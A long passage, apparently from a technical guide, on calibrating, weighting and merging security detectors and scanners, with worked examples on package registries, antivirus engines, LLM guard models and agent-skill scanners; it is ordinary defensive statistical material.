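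So a high result can come from scores that are far too high for the real stream of alerts. It does show that true alerts tend to score high and false ones low. But a team that wants to read 0.7 as a 70% chance needs to compare its ordinary Brier score or log loss with that of a system that always gives the base rate.

### How many labelled items does this take?

If 1 package in 1,000 is bad, a random sample with 100 bad packages has to contain about 100,000. At five minutes each, that is more than 8,000 hours of review. As with estimating the base rate, it is far cheaper to sample by score band. The registry could review all 830 packages on which at least two detectors fired, plus 500 from each of the other four groups:

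| Group | Packages | Reviewed | Bad packages expected | Weight per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three alarms | 830 | 830 | 50 | 1 |
| Only A | 1,726 | 500 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Only B | 4,418 | 500 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| Only C | 9,309 | 500 | 0.4 | 18.6 |
| None | 83,718 | 500 | 0.1 | 167 |

These 2,830 reviews should find about 57 bad packages, while a random sample of the same size would contain about three. The share of bad packages within each group needs no correction, but figures for the whole registry, including the Brier score and ECE, need the weights in the last column. Without the weights, these figures would describe a registry where 2% of packages are bad.

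If the registry adds malware from an archive, however, it selects those packages by their label instead of their score. This changes the share of malicious packages at every score, so the results need the base-rate correction.

More careful review can't make up for a shortage of high-scoring packages. Even if the registry reviews all 22 packages with three alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 35% to 73%. Narrowing that to 5 percentage points either way would take about 380 such packages, which means waiting for 1.7 million uploads. The group that matters most for automatic blocking is therefore the hardest to calibrate. A smooth curve can use data from lower scores to help estimate this group's probability, but only if the curve has the right shape. The 17% from Platt scaling is an example of the error that the wrong shape can cause.

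### Does calibration carry over to new data?

The best recent evidence comes from guard models, language models that decide whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. Several gave most of their decisions a confidence above 90%. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers. On prompts that attackers had disguised, the guard model WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

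The usual fix for miscalibrated probabilities is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), six general-purpose language models judged about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, and temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 corrected them best. At a temperature of 9, a stated 99% becomes about 62%. Fitting the temperature on half the items cut expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

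The same method helped much less when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset and used it on the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. The average for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on answers, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The two studies used different models, but much of the gap probably comes from the data. Hu's two halves came from the same pool, and that similarity can't be assumed in deployment.

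Temperature scaling also can't correct for rare events. It moves every probability towards 50% but never across it, so a model trained on balanced data would still give most flagged packages more than a 50% chance of being bad. Platt scaling can correct for this through B.

A low ECE doesn't make a model a good moderator either. Among the five models Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of harmful items. Hu also calculates ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, which clearly shows that it flags too much. But these separate ECEs are misleading as a test of calibration, because even correct probabilities fail it. In the running example, the correct probabilities average 11% across the bad packages, while the actual rate in that group is 100%.

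Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, asked whether a second model could estimate the chance that a guard model's decision was right. They trained on 12 of 13 datasets and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The best estimator ranked decisions reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.78, but its raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.21, and no other estimator had an ECE below 0.20. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the values as accuracy in production, and suggest using them to choose which decisions to review.

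Sometimes a model gives every answer the same confidence, which leaves nothing to calibrate. Canale fine-tuned small language models to close false alerts, and their output gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example did. A rule that let a model close an alert only at 0.9 or above therefore had no effect. Canale suggests calculating the confidence from the model's internal probability for its verdict and calibrating that on held-out alerts, but didn't test this.

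### Drift

Even a well-calibrated score can go out of date while its ranking stays nearly perfect. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of Windows programs and tested it on the following eleven months. The classifier's AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to give 0.1% false positives gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

The AUROC hardly changes because only a small share of harmless files is affected. Moving another 0.5% of harmless files to the top of the ranking would lower it by at most 0.005. Precision falls much more. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious and the classifier catches 97% of malicious files, about 49% of its alarms are correct at the intended false positive rate, compared with about 14% at a rate of 0.62%.

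Malware families absent from the training data also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these families, compared with 97% to 99% from familiar ones. Retraining every month kept overall detection at 95% or above.

Thresholds can miss their target false-alarm rate even when nothing changes over time. Canale set thresholds on three versions of the simulated company, then tested them unchanged on seven others. The better pipelines averaged 8.7 to 11 false alarms a day, close to the budget of ten, but each exceeded the budget in two to four of the seven versions.

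Canale recommends watching the alert rate, which needs no labels, instead of the AUROC. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) builds on the same idea by deriving thresholds from the number of alerts a team wants, and uses them to regulate about 2,500 detectors that scored 1.5 million events. If the alert rate keeps drifting from the calculated rate, the detector's model no longer fits the data.

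A higher alert rate could also mean more attacks, and reviewing a few alerts is usually enough to tell whether it does. In the malware example, a random sample of 50 alerts would include about 25 real ones at the intended false positive rate and about 7 if that rate were 0.62%.

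## What can be done with few or no confirmed labels?

A registry with no labelled packages can still measure how often each detector fires. If bad packages are rare, almost every package that sets off a detector is harmless, so the share of all packages it fires on is close to its false positive rate. For example, Detector A fires on 2.06% of packages, and its false positive rate is 2%.

This makes the author's folder of known malware useful. Dividing A's 60% detection rate on that folder by A's firing rate gives a likelihood ratio of 29, close to the correct 30, even though the 60% was badly wrong as a statement of confidence. The same division gives 9.9 for B and 4.0 for C, and nobody has to label a package at the registry. The method requires the malware in the folder to resemble what attackers are uploading now. Canale's discount for rules that fire often relies on the same link between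 firing and false alarms.

The shortcut fails for the best checks. Here is A beside a much more precise check, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| | Detector A | Precise check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.01% |
| Firing rate | 2.06% | 0.07% |
| Correct likelihood ratio | 30 | 6,000 |
| Likelihood ratio from the firing rate | 29 | 857 |
| Correct precision | 2.9% | 86% |
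| Precision from the firing rate | 2.8% | 46% |

Most of the precise check's alarms are real, so its firing rate is seven times its false positive rate. Using a check's firing rate to estimate its false positive rate gives a figure that is too high by a factor of about one plus the odds that an alarm is right. The error is under 10% when precision is below 9%, but it grows as precision rises.

Subtracting the expected number of true alarms would fix this if the registry knew its base rate exactly. But if it assumes 0.12% when the true rate is 0.1%, the precise check's estimated false positive rate comes out negative. It's safer to review some alarms. The check flags only 70 packages in 100,000, and a reviewer who opens 20 of those 70 should find about 17 bad ones.

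The shortcut also fails when "bad" is a broad category. About two in five skills in the pool that Xiong and Zhang audited needed human review, and the language-model scanner flagged about 35% of the pool, almost twice its false positive rate.

### The author's confidence as a starting point

Once reviewers have opened a few of a check's alarms, the registry has to weigh the results against the author's opinion. A Beta distribution is convenient for this. Beta(*a*, *b*) describes what we believe about a check's precision as if we had already seen *a* correct alarms and *b* false ones. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each reviewed alarm adds 1 to *a* if it was correct or to *b* if it was false.

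Suppose the registry treats A's hand-set 0.6 as equivalent to five imaginary cases, three correct and two false. Reviewers then open ten of A's alarms and find all ten false, which happens about three times in four at A's real precision of 3%. The distribution changes from Beta(3, 2) to Beta(3, 12), and the estimate of A's precision falls from 60% to 20%.

| Weight given to the author's 0.6 | After ten alarms, none correct | After 100 alarms, three correct |
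|---|---|---|
| 2 imaginary cases | 10% | 4.1% |
| 5 imaginary cases | 20% | 5.7% |
| 20 imaginary cases | 40% | 12.5% |

Enough data eventually corrects a bad opinion, but this can take a long time if the opinion was given a lot of weight. Even the 20% in the middle row would be a serious error in a merged score, because at this base rate it implies a likelihood ratio of about 250 instead of 30.

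A registry can use the results of earlier checks to choose a better starting point. Roundy, Hart and colleagues did this in *Smoke Detector* (2017) for a monitoring service that received more than 70,000 types of security event. They scored each type by how often it occurred on the same machine and day as a *primary indicator*, an event that analysts already trusted as a sign of compromise. They fitted a Beta distribution to the scores of types seen at least ten times, then adjusted it to put more weight on low scores, giving Beta(0.0499, 0.8944).

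That prior distribution has a mean of about 5% and carries less weight than a single observed case. Ten occurrences without a primary indicator lower the estimate to 0.5%, while ten that each have one raise it to 92%. Just one occurrence with a primary indicator raises it to 54%, so the prior holds down estimates for very rare events less than its mean suggests.

### Learning from agreement

Even if nobody has reviewed any alarms, how often the detectors agree gives some information about their accuracy. Suppose three detectors label every item "bad" or "harmless", with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Assume that half the items are bad, that each detector is equally accurate on bad and harmless items, and that their errors are independent. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 74% of the time (0.72 + 0.02). The first and third agree 66% of the time, and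 the second and third 62%.

Someone who sees only those three agreement rates can recover the accuracies. Let e be twice a check's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two checks, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their e values. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so for the first check

e² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

That makes e equal to 0.8 and the accuracy 90%. But e could also be −0.8, because checks with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often. The method works only if we already know that most of the checks are better than chance.

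Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, which lets every observer have different error rates for different kinds of item. Applied to detectors, it goes like this:

1. Give each item a rough starting probability of being bad, such as the share of detectors that fired on it.
2. Treat the probabilities as fractional labels, so that an item at 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a bad item and 0.7 of a harmless one. Calculate the base rate and every detector's detection and false positive rates from them.
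3. Put those rates into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is the loop that Saerens and colleagues used to estimate a base rate, except that the detectors' rates are now unknown too. It needs at least three detectors. Three detectors have eight possible combined results, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns (the base rate and two rates per detector). Two detectors give only three numbers for five unknowns.

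*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to producing training data. Users write small rules, called labelling functions, that vote for one of two classes or abstain. In the spam example from *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), a rule might vote "spam" if an email asks for a money transfer and "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contacts. The program estimates how often each rule votes and how often its votes are right, turns the votes into a probability for each item, and trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities.

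Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on three tasks that involved extracting facts from news and scientific articles. It improved the F1 score by an average of 2.34 points over running the same rules in a fixed order and taking the first answer, even though experts had often spent weeks tuning that order. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes the software built on this idea. Models built with it came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

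Those are good results, but security checks are a harder case. The simple version of the model assumes that the two classes are equally common, and its guarantees cover rules that vote on 30% to 50% of items and are right 80% to 90% of the time. Most security checks also either vote "bad" or abstain. Such checks never contradict one another, so the simple model would estimate that all of them are 100% accurate. A registry would need some rules that vote "harmless", perhaps for publishers with a long record, or would have to count abstentions as votes, as the Dawid–Skene method can.

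### Rare attacks and copied checks

When attacks are rare, most packages that two detectors both flag are false alarms. A and B both flag about 130 of the registry's 100,000 packages, and they would both flag 104 if they were unrelated. The method has to learn from the excess of 26, but the total typically varies by about 11 in either direction by chance. For B and C, the excess is 13, which is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 23.

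More uploads would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't fix the larger problem that harmless packages can cause an excess too. If A and B both flag the same unusual installer, their false alarms will overlap. A correlation of less than 0.01 between their false alarms would be enough to double the excess, and the model would treat all of it as evidence about malware.

Copied checks are the extreme case. Suppose the registry adds an exact copy of A without marking it as a copy in the program. The two never disagree, and the model can fit that only by treating both as always right. Its best fit therefore classes a package as bad exactly when A fires. It estimates a base rate of 2.06%, and a detection rate of 100% with no false positives for A, although 97% of A's alarms are false. B fires on 6.3% of the packages that A flags and 5.0% of the rest, so the model estimates B's likelihood ratio as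 1.3 instead of 10.

In data programming, users can list which rules are near-duplicates, which correct others and which reinforce each other, and the program then estimates how strong those links are. Supplying the links raised the F1 score by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names. This covers only the copies that users know about, so it doesn't help if two vendors have licensed the same engine without disclosing it.

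### Antivirus engines

That is a real problem on VirusTotal, where this approach has its longest record in security. Researchers who need malware labels have usually counted how many of VirusTotal's engines flag a file and picked a threshold. In *Better Malware Ground Truth*, Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015) instead fitted a hidden-truth model of the Dawid–Skene kind to 279,327 files. It predicted the files' eventual labels more accurately than any "at least k engines" rule. They also trained a logistic regression on 100 randomly chosen labelled files, which caught 80% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 60% for the best threshold.

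In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues objected that Kantchelian and colleagues had treated the engines as independent and had assumed, in place of real ground truth, that VirusTotal's own labels were settled four weeks after a file arrived. Zhu and colleagues followed 14,423 files for over a year and found groups of engines whose labels changed together. Six engines, including BitDefender and GData, gave nearly identical label histories on about 98% of files.

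They also made 120 disguised versions of known ransomware and used the same tools to disguise 80 copies of two harmless programs. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the harmless files, apparently because they treat any disguise as suspicious. A threshold high enough to reach 95% precision on this test missed about half of the ransomware. The test started from only six programs, so the exact figures may not generalise. But it does show why agreement between engines can mislead, since engines with the same flaw will make the same mistakes.

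Thresholds have stayed popular anyway. In Zhu and colleagues' survey of 115 papers, 50 labeled a sample malicious if a single engine flagged it. *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds on Android apps changed noticeably within four months. *DomainHarvester* (2024) reports that three engines accounted for more than 80% of the false positives on web domains when one detection was enough to label a domain malicious. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) still uses a plain count, with a threshold of four.

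The most developed successor, *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), addresses the different question of which family a malicious file belongs to. It adapts the Dawid–Skene approach to about 40 million files and more than 50,000 families, and it counts related products that give the same answer as one vote. On two collections with independently established families, it was 64% and 57% accurate, about 5 points better on average than taking the most common answer. In one collection, no engine named the right family for 19% of the files, so no weighting of the votes could have recovered it.

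The model's own probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, although it was wrong on more than a third of files. Joyce and colleagues therefore trained a second model on labelled files to estimate when the first was right. In the collection where accuracy was 64%, labels with a confidence of at least 70% were about 90% accurate. So the program needed labelled files to estimate how reliable its results were, but not to combine the engines.

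### Spreading suspicion from known incidents

A security team may have a short list of confirmed incidents but no labels for most of its data. *Smoke Detector*, developed at Symantec, starts from such a list. Its data covered about 53 million *machine-days* (one machine on one day), of which 1,086 contained known incidents. The program links each machine-day to every type of event that occurred on it. It then simulates a walker who starts at a known incident, moves to one of its events, then to another machine-day with that event, and so on. At each step the walker has a 15% chance of jumping back to a known incident. The walker most often visits machine-days that share many events with confirmed incidents, either directly or through other machine-days.

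The event scores described earlier serve as weights, so the walker is more likely to move to events that tend to accompany primary indicators. The weights made little difference in finding incidents the company already knew about. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the unlabelled machine-days, the program found 96.4% of known incidents with the weights and 95.6% without them.

One per cent of 53 million machine-days is still over 500,000, so the more useful test was at the very top of the ranking. An incident responder reviewed 100 of the top 708 unlabelled cases. After weighting, about 81% were critical incidents or worse, which Roundy and colleagues extrapolate to 19% more critical incidents than the service had found by itself. Their "1.3% FP rate" is the share of the reviewed top cases that the responder judged false, not a false positive rate in the usual sense.

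The figures are impressive but rest on one person's judgments. The event scores also helped correct earlier hand-set labels. Analysts re-examined 840 event types that they had dismissed as noise but that scored above 0.9, and promoted 280 to primary indicators and 342 to supporting evidence. Because the method relies on resemblance to known incidents, it would rank a new kind of attack that shares no events with them near the bottom.

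### Ranking risk factors in tiers

CrowdStrike had even fewer confirmed cases, 28, when it built a system to catch intruders who misuse its own security platform, for example by logging in with a stolen account and switching off detections. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes how investigators sorted risk factors into ordered tiers instead of giving each one a number. A link to a known attack group is "extremely bad", a suspicious VPN is "very bad", and creating a new user is "slightly bad". Two further tiers hold reassuring factors.

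For each source of data, a formula turns the tiers into a score:

R = b + D + L − G, kept between 0 and 1.

Here b is a base score, D comes from the worst tier present, L from the less serious bad tiers, and G from the reassuring factors. A tier with n factors contributes W × (1 − e^(−αn)), where W is the tier's weight, so each extra factor adds less than the one before. The worst tier present gets full weight, and lower tiers get less. The system combines these scores with a measure of how unusual the event is.

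The formula is meant to keep many minor findings from outweighing a serious one, and to make the score rise with every additional bad finding. The formula alone doesn't guarantee the second property. Suppose α is 0.5, the full weights are 0.6 for "extremely bad" and 0.5 for "very bad", and the "very bad" weight drops to 0.1 when something worse is present. Five "very bad" factors then score 0.46, but adding an "extremely bad" one lowers the score to 0.33. Anyone who copies the design needs to choose weights that prevent this.

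The new system caught 11 of the 28 known cases with 30% fewer alerts than the old rules, which caught one. But Drew and colleagues had tuned the weights on the same cases, so that comparison is too favourable to the new system. A five-month live trial is better evidence. Investigators reviewed 173 of the new system's alerts and found 23 real cases, a precision of 13.3%. The old rules produced 71 real cases from 1,925 reviewed alerts, or 3.7%. The high and critical rules had missed 19 of the new system's 23 cases.

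The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tiers, because the new system also had more data and an anomaly detector. Still, it makes sense to ask experts for tiers when they have few cases to learn from, because people can often tell that one finding is worse than another but not whether it should score 0.6 or 0.7.

### Which cases to label first

Labeling a random sample is mostly wasted effort when attacks are rare. Kantchelian and colleagues benefited a lot from labels for 100 random files, but 100 random packages from the example registry would probably include no malicious ones.

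Alarms from rare checks are a better place to start, because their firing rates are the least reliable and a few reviews settle the matter. Cases where the review could change a decision come next. Koc and colleagues suggest concentrating human review on skills that only one scanner flags, conflicts between scanners, skills that got a clean verdict despite a warning, high-risk categories and skills that include code. They also suggest recording each skill's purpose, access and handling of secrets separately instead of under one label.

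One review can cover a group of similar cases. Roundy and colleagues grouped their 708 top-ranked cases by similarity and found 25 clusters, which contained about 30% of the cases. The responder judged one representative from each cluster and 75 other cases. Each representative's judgment applied to its whole cluster, so 100 reviews covered 291 cases.

Some of the items labeled have to be ones that no detector flagged, as when estimating the base rate. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, the annotators judged that 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged did need review.

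Reviewers who favour disputed cases need to record how likely each case was to be chosen. Suppose the registry labels only packages on which exactly one of A and B fires, and that B is the one that fired on 40% of the bad packages and 72% of the harmless ones. An analyst who forgot how the sample was chosen would conclude that B's alarm is evidence that a package is harmless. Weighting each case by the number of packages it represents isn't enough to correct this, because the sample contains no packages on which both detectors fired or neither did, and some of those need labels too.

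### Labels from another model

A language model could supply the missing labels. Every skill in Koc and colleagues' dataset has a verdict from ClawScan, and GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of those verdicts. But SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, so ClawScan and SkillSpector may agree because they process text in similar ways and make similar mistakes.

In the running example, suppose A is a language-model scanner and the model that supplies the labels repeats half of A's false alarms. Of A's 2,058 alarms, 60 are correct and another 999 are wrongly labeled "bad", so A's precision appears to be 51% instead of 3%. A calibration curve fitted to these labels would look excellent despite the error. Collecting more labels from the same model, or using it to label fresh test packages, would give 51% again.

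A labelling model's verdicts are still useful for deciding which packages people should review. To measure the scanners, a registry needs at least a modest sample judged by people who haven't seen any scanner's output, as in Xiong and Zhang's audit. The registry can use the same sample to check how often the labelling model is wrong, and whether it tends to be wrong on the same packages as the scanners.

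## What happens when independently built check sets are merged?

A registry can often catch more with little extra work by adding checks that other people have published. Merging them with its own checks raises four problems that are easy to miss when each set worked well by itself: false alarms accumulate, copied checks count twice, scores are on different scales, and the checks may be designed to detect different things.

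### False alarms add up

Suppose a registry collects 200 checks, each of which fires on only 0.1% of harmless packages. If the false alarms are independent, the share of harmless packages that set off at least one check is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 = 18%.

Adding another 200 checks of the same quality raises the share of harmless packages flagged by at least one check to 33%. The three detectors A, B and C together flag 16%, because each has a much higher false positive rate. The total depends little on whether the checks are independent. The first 200 would flag 20% of harmless packages if no two ever fired on the same one, and only heavy overlap would keep the total low.

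To keep the merged set's false-alarm rate to 1%, each check could fire on only about 1 harmless package in 20,000. Few authors can verify that, because being 95% confident about one check takes about 60,000 harmless packages without an alarm. Testing the merged set is much easier, because the registry can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1% if no check fires on any of 300 randomly chosen harmless packages.

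One careless rule can cause as many false alarms as 200 careful ones. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) tested public rules for YARA, a language for describing patterns in malicious files, on 2,000 harmless files. A rule that looks for a standard Windows function fired on 372 of them, or 18.6%. A rule that looks for base64, a common way of writing data as text, fired on 1,337, or 67%. At least three repositories had adopted each rule. An automatic quality checker, which reads rules without running them on files, gave such shared rules an average score of 99.45 out of 100.

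False alarms also add up when one verdict covers many items. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied Skills.sh, a registry that lists agent skills stored in GitHub repositories. They found that 19% of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner. When they counted a repository as malicious if any of its skills had a flag, 46% of repositories qualified, as did 61% of those with more than 1,000 installs. The average repository held about seven skills. If every repository had been that size and flags had fallen at random, nearly 80% would have had at least one flag. The actual share was lower because repositories varied in size and flags were clustered.

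A noisy check can still be useful if its alarm alone isn't enough to classify a package as bad. In the running example, A and B together catch 80 of the 100 bad packages and flag about 6,900 harmless ones. If any one alarm is enough, adding C catches 8 more bad packages but flags 9,300 more harmless ones. If C is used as supporting evidence instead, a package that A and B have both flagged has a 55% probability of being bad when C also flags it, compared with 17% when C doesn't.

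### Copies and shared mistakes

That 55% assumes the three detectors are independent. Suppose the companies behind B and C quietly replace their own engines with A's. Three alarms then give no more information than one, so a package that sets off all three has a 2.9% chance of being bad. A registry that still multiplies the old likelihood ratios of 30, 10 and 4 gets 55%. Measuring B and C again makes the error worse, because each now has a ratio of 30 and the product of all three gives 96%. The individual ratios are correct, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer because nobody has measured how often the detectors fire together.

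Partial overlap is probably more common. Once A has fired, the likelihood ratio of B's alarm is

(share of A's correct alarms on which B also fires) / (share of A's false alarms on which B also fires).

If the detectors are independent, B's ratio is 50% / 5%, or 10. But if A and B both match something in a popular installer, B might fire on 20% of A's false alarms. B's ratio would then drop to 2.5, and the chance that a package with both alarms is bad would fall from 23% to 7%, before considering C.

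Overlap among the bad packages that A and B catch has the opposite effect, making two alarms together stronger evidence. If B caught only bad packages that A also catches, B would fire on 83% of A's correct alarms, and with independent false alarms its ratio would be nearly 17. However, the pair would catch 60% of bad packages instead of 80%.

Holzbauer and colleagues found signs that different skill scanners raise the same false alarms. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analyser rated high-risk, sampled 2,887 for which they could examine the surrounding GitHub project, and had a model compare each skill with its project. Only 15 remained suspicious. That test may be too lenient, because an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two people also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all benign, but with a sample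 that small, as many as 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

Tools can share blind spots too. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on leaked passwords and keys in web applications. Together, the scanners missed 27 of 194 known credentials (13.9%). Only manual analysis had found those 27. A clean result from all nine scanners therefore doesn't show that an application has no leaks.

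A different kind of tool usually adds more than another tool of the same kind. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) compared how well the two kinds find memory errors in C and C++ programs. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, while static analysers examine its code without running it. Of 112 known vulnerabilities, the fuzzers found 43 and the static analysers 40, with only 10 in common. If the two approaches had been independent, they would have shared about 15. Within each kind, one tool found most of the vulnerabilities. AFL++ found 37 of the fuzzers' 43, and CodeQL found nearly all of the static analysers' 40.

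*CASTLE* (2025) also penalizes a combination for its false alarms. It tests tools on 250 small C programs, 150 of which have a flaw, and gives at least 5 points for finding the flaw, 2 for correctly reporting nothing, and −1 for each false finding. CodeQL scored 634, and ESBMC, which tries to prove mathematically that a program can't fail, scored 661. Together they scored 814, because each finds flaws that the other can't. If two tools mostly find the same flaws, the pair can score lower than either one alone, because their false findings still add up.

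These scores favour merging more than a package registry should, because a correct finding offsets at least five false ones and more than half of the programs have a flaw. A better tool can also beat a good combination. GPT-o3 Mini, a language model from early 2025, scored 977 alone.

### Different scales and different questions

If one check set gives scores from 0 to 1 and another uses the Core Rule Set's 2 to 5 points, adding the raw numbers makes the second set's weakest rule, at 2 points, outweigh A, B and C together, which total 1.5. Dividing the second set's points by 5 brings its scores within the 0 to 1 range, but gives its weakest rule 0.4, the same as C, without evidence that the two are equally reliable.

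Merging also requires a rule for missing scores. In Corelight's conversion table, a Notice with unknown severity gets a 2, which ranks it above Notices with a known severity of 5, 6 or 7. That may be sensible caution, but someone who sees only the converted number can't tell a missing severity from a low one.

Replacing every score with a measured likelihood ratio would solve the problem of scale, but only if the checks are evidence about the same thing. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, compared how agent-skill scanners and benchmarks define their risk categories. Of 90 pairs of categories, one pair was equivalent, 9 had one category inside the other, 26 partly overlapped and 54 had nothing in common. (They selected the pairs to cover different degrees of similarity, so these aren't shares of all possible pairs.)

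Category names don't reliably show whether two scanners check for the same thing. Caterpillar and SkillSpector both have a category called "Data Exfiltration", but Caterpillar's covers sending data out with common download tools, while SkillSpector's also includes collecting secrets and inspecting sensitive folders. Scanners can also report the same behavior under different names. One skill instructs the agent to download a script and run it immediately. Cisco's scanner reports this command as a supply-chain attack because it installs software without pinning the version, while Caterpillar reports it as remote code execution, filed under data exfiltration. A pipeline that counts categories would count this one command as two risks.

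Gao and colleagues listed the attack methods that each scanner reported for each skill. Their main result is that about 80% of the entries were each reported by only one scanner, both for ordinary marketplace skills and for known malicious ones. Some of those entries are additional discoveries, but others are different names for something another scanner also found.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

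The ClawHub study shows both problems on a large scale. Koc and colleagues report that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one of the scanners. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was at most 0.082.

| Pair | Skills both flag | Expected by chance | Share of all skills either flags | Share of the smaller set of flags | Kappa |
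|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 6.5% | 13% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 9.4% | 63% | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 10.4% | 79% | 0.082 |

The scanners overlap more than the headline figures suggest. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, while static analysis flagged only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434, the two would have agreed on just 13.5% of the skills flagged by either, with a kappa of 0.14. It actually flagged 79% of them. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner, mainly because it flags nearly half the registry. Comparing overlap with chance is more useful for merging scores, and every pair of scanners overlaps 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as chance would predict.

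Koc and colleagues also report how often each scanner flagged the skills that ClawScan called clean, suspicious or malicious. A language model gave those verdicts after seeing the scanner results, so likelihood ratios based on the verdicts describe how a flag relates to ClawScan's judgment, which may be wrong.

| Scanner | Flags among 41,743 clean skills | Flags among 25,504 suspicious skills | Flags among 206 malicious skills |
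|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 1,847 (4.4%) | 3,228 (12.7%) | 150 (72.8%) |
| Static analysis | 1,355 (3.2%) | 3,053 (12.0%) | 26 (12.6%) |
| SkillSpector | 13,633 (32.7%) | 19,209 (75.3%) | 14 (6.8%) |

A SkillSpector flag is 75.3 / 32.7, or about 2.3, times as common among suspicious skills as among clean ones. To test for "malicious" instead, we compare the malicious skills with all the others. SkillSpector flags 6.8% of the malicious skills and 48.8% of the rest, a ratio of about 0.14. The same calculations for the other scanners give:

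| Scanner | Ratio for suspicious against clean | Ratio for malicious against all others | Share of its flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 2.9 | 9.6 | 2.9% |
| Static analysis | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.6% |
| SkillSpector | 2.3 | 0.14 | 0.04% |

A SkillSpector flag makes a skill more likely to be suspicious but less likely to be malicious. On the deciban scale, it would add 3.6 points to a total for suspicious skills and subtract 8.6 from a total for malicious ones. VirusTotal is by far the best of the three at picking out malicious skills. Even so, 97% of the skills it flags aren't malicious according to ClawScan, because malicious skills make up only 0.3% of the registry. A detector's weight therefore can't be fixed until someone decides whether the total should estimate the chance that a skill is suspicious or the chance that it is malicious.

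Koc and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that malware is usually in the bundled files that VirusTotal checks, not in the instructions and permissions that SkillSpector assesses. That seems plausible, but the 0.14 may be too low because they count a missing or failed scan as no flag. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, which could include all 192 malicious skills that it didn't flag. If it never scanned a skill, the lack of a flag isn't evidence that it would have missed the malware.

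"Malicious" covers more than one question here too. ClawScan gave that verdict to a browser-automation skill that openly advertises ways around bot detection, although the skill may not harm the person who installs it. About a quarter of the malicious skills had no flag from any scanner, and ClawScan relied on other information, such as where they came from.

Multiplying the ratios works fairly well for separating suspicious skills from clean ones. With malicious skills excluded, it predicts that 54% of skills flagged only by SkillSpector are suspicious, which matches ClawScan's verdicts. It predicts 16% for skills with no flags, where the actual share is 17%, and about 70% for skills flagged by VirusTotal or static analysis, alone or with other scanners, where the actual share is 65%. The overlap between these three scanners therefore causes only a little double counting, at least when a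 language model supplies the labels.

Xiong and Zhang's human labels allow a rough comparison. For whether a skill needs human review, a flag from static analysis has a ratio of 4.7, one from the registry's language-model scanner 3.3, and one from VirusTotal 1.6. Static analysis again has the highest ratio, but VirusTotal has a lower ratio than it did against ClawScan's verdicts. The sample was small, and uncertainty about static analysis's false positive rate alone means its ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 15.

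### Joining alerts from unlike sensors

A pipeline must identify which findings describe the same event before it weighs the evidence. Valdes and Skinner proposed a method for this in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001). Their system received alerts from network monitors, programs on individual machines, and commercial products, which all described attacks differently. It compared the broad class of attack instead of the name, so two reports of a probe matched perfectly even when one tool called it "mscan" and another called it "portsweep".

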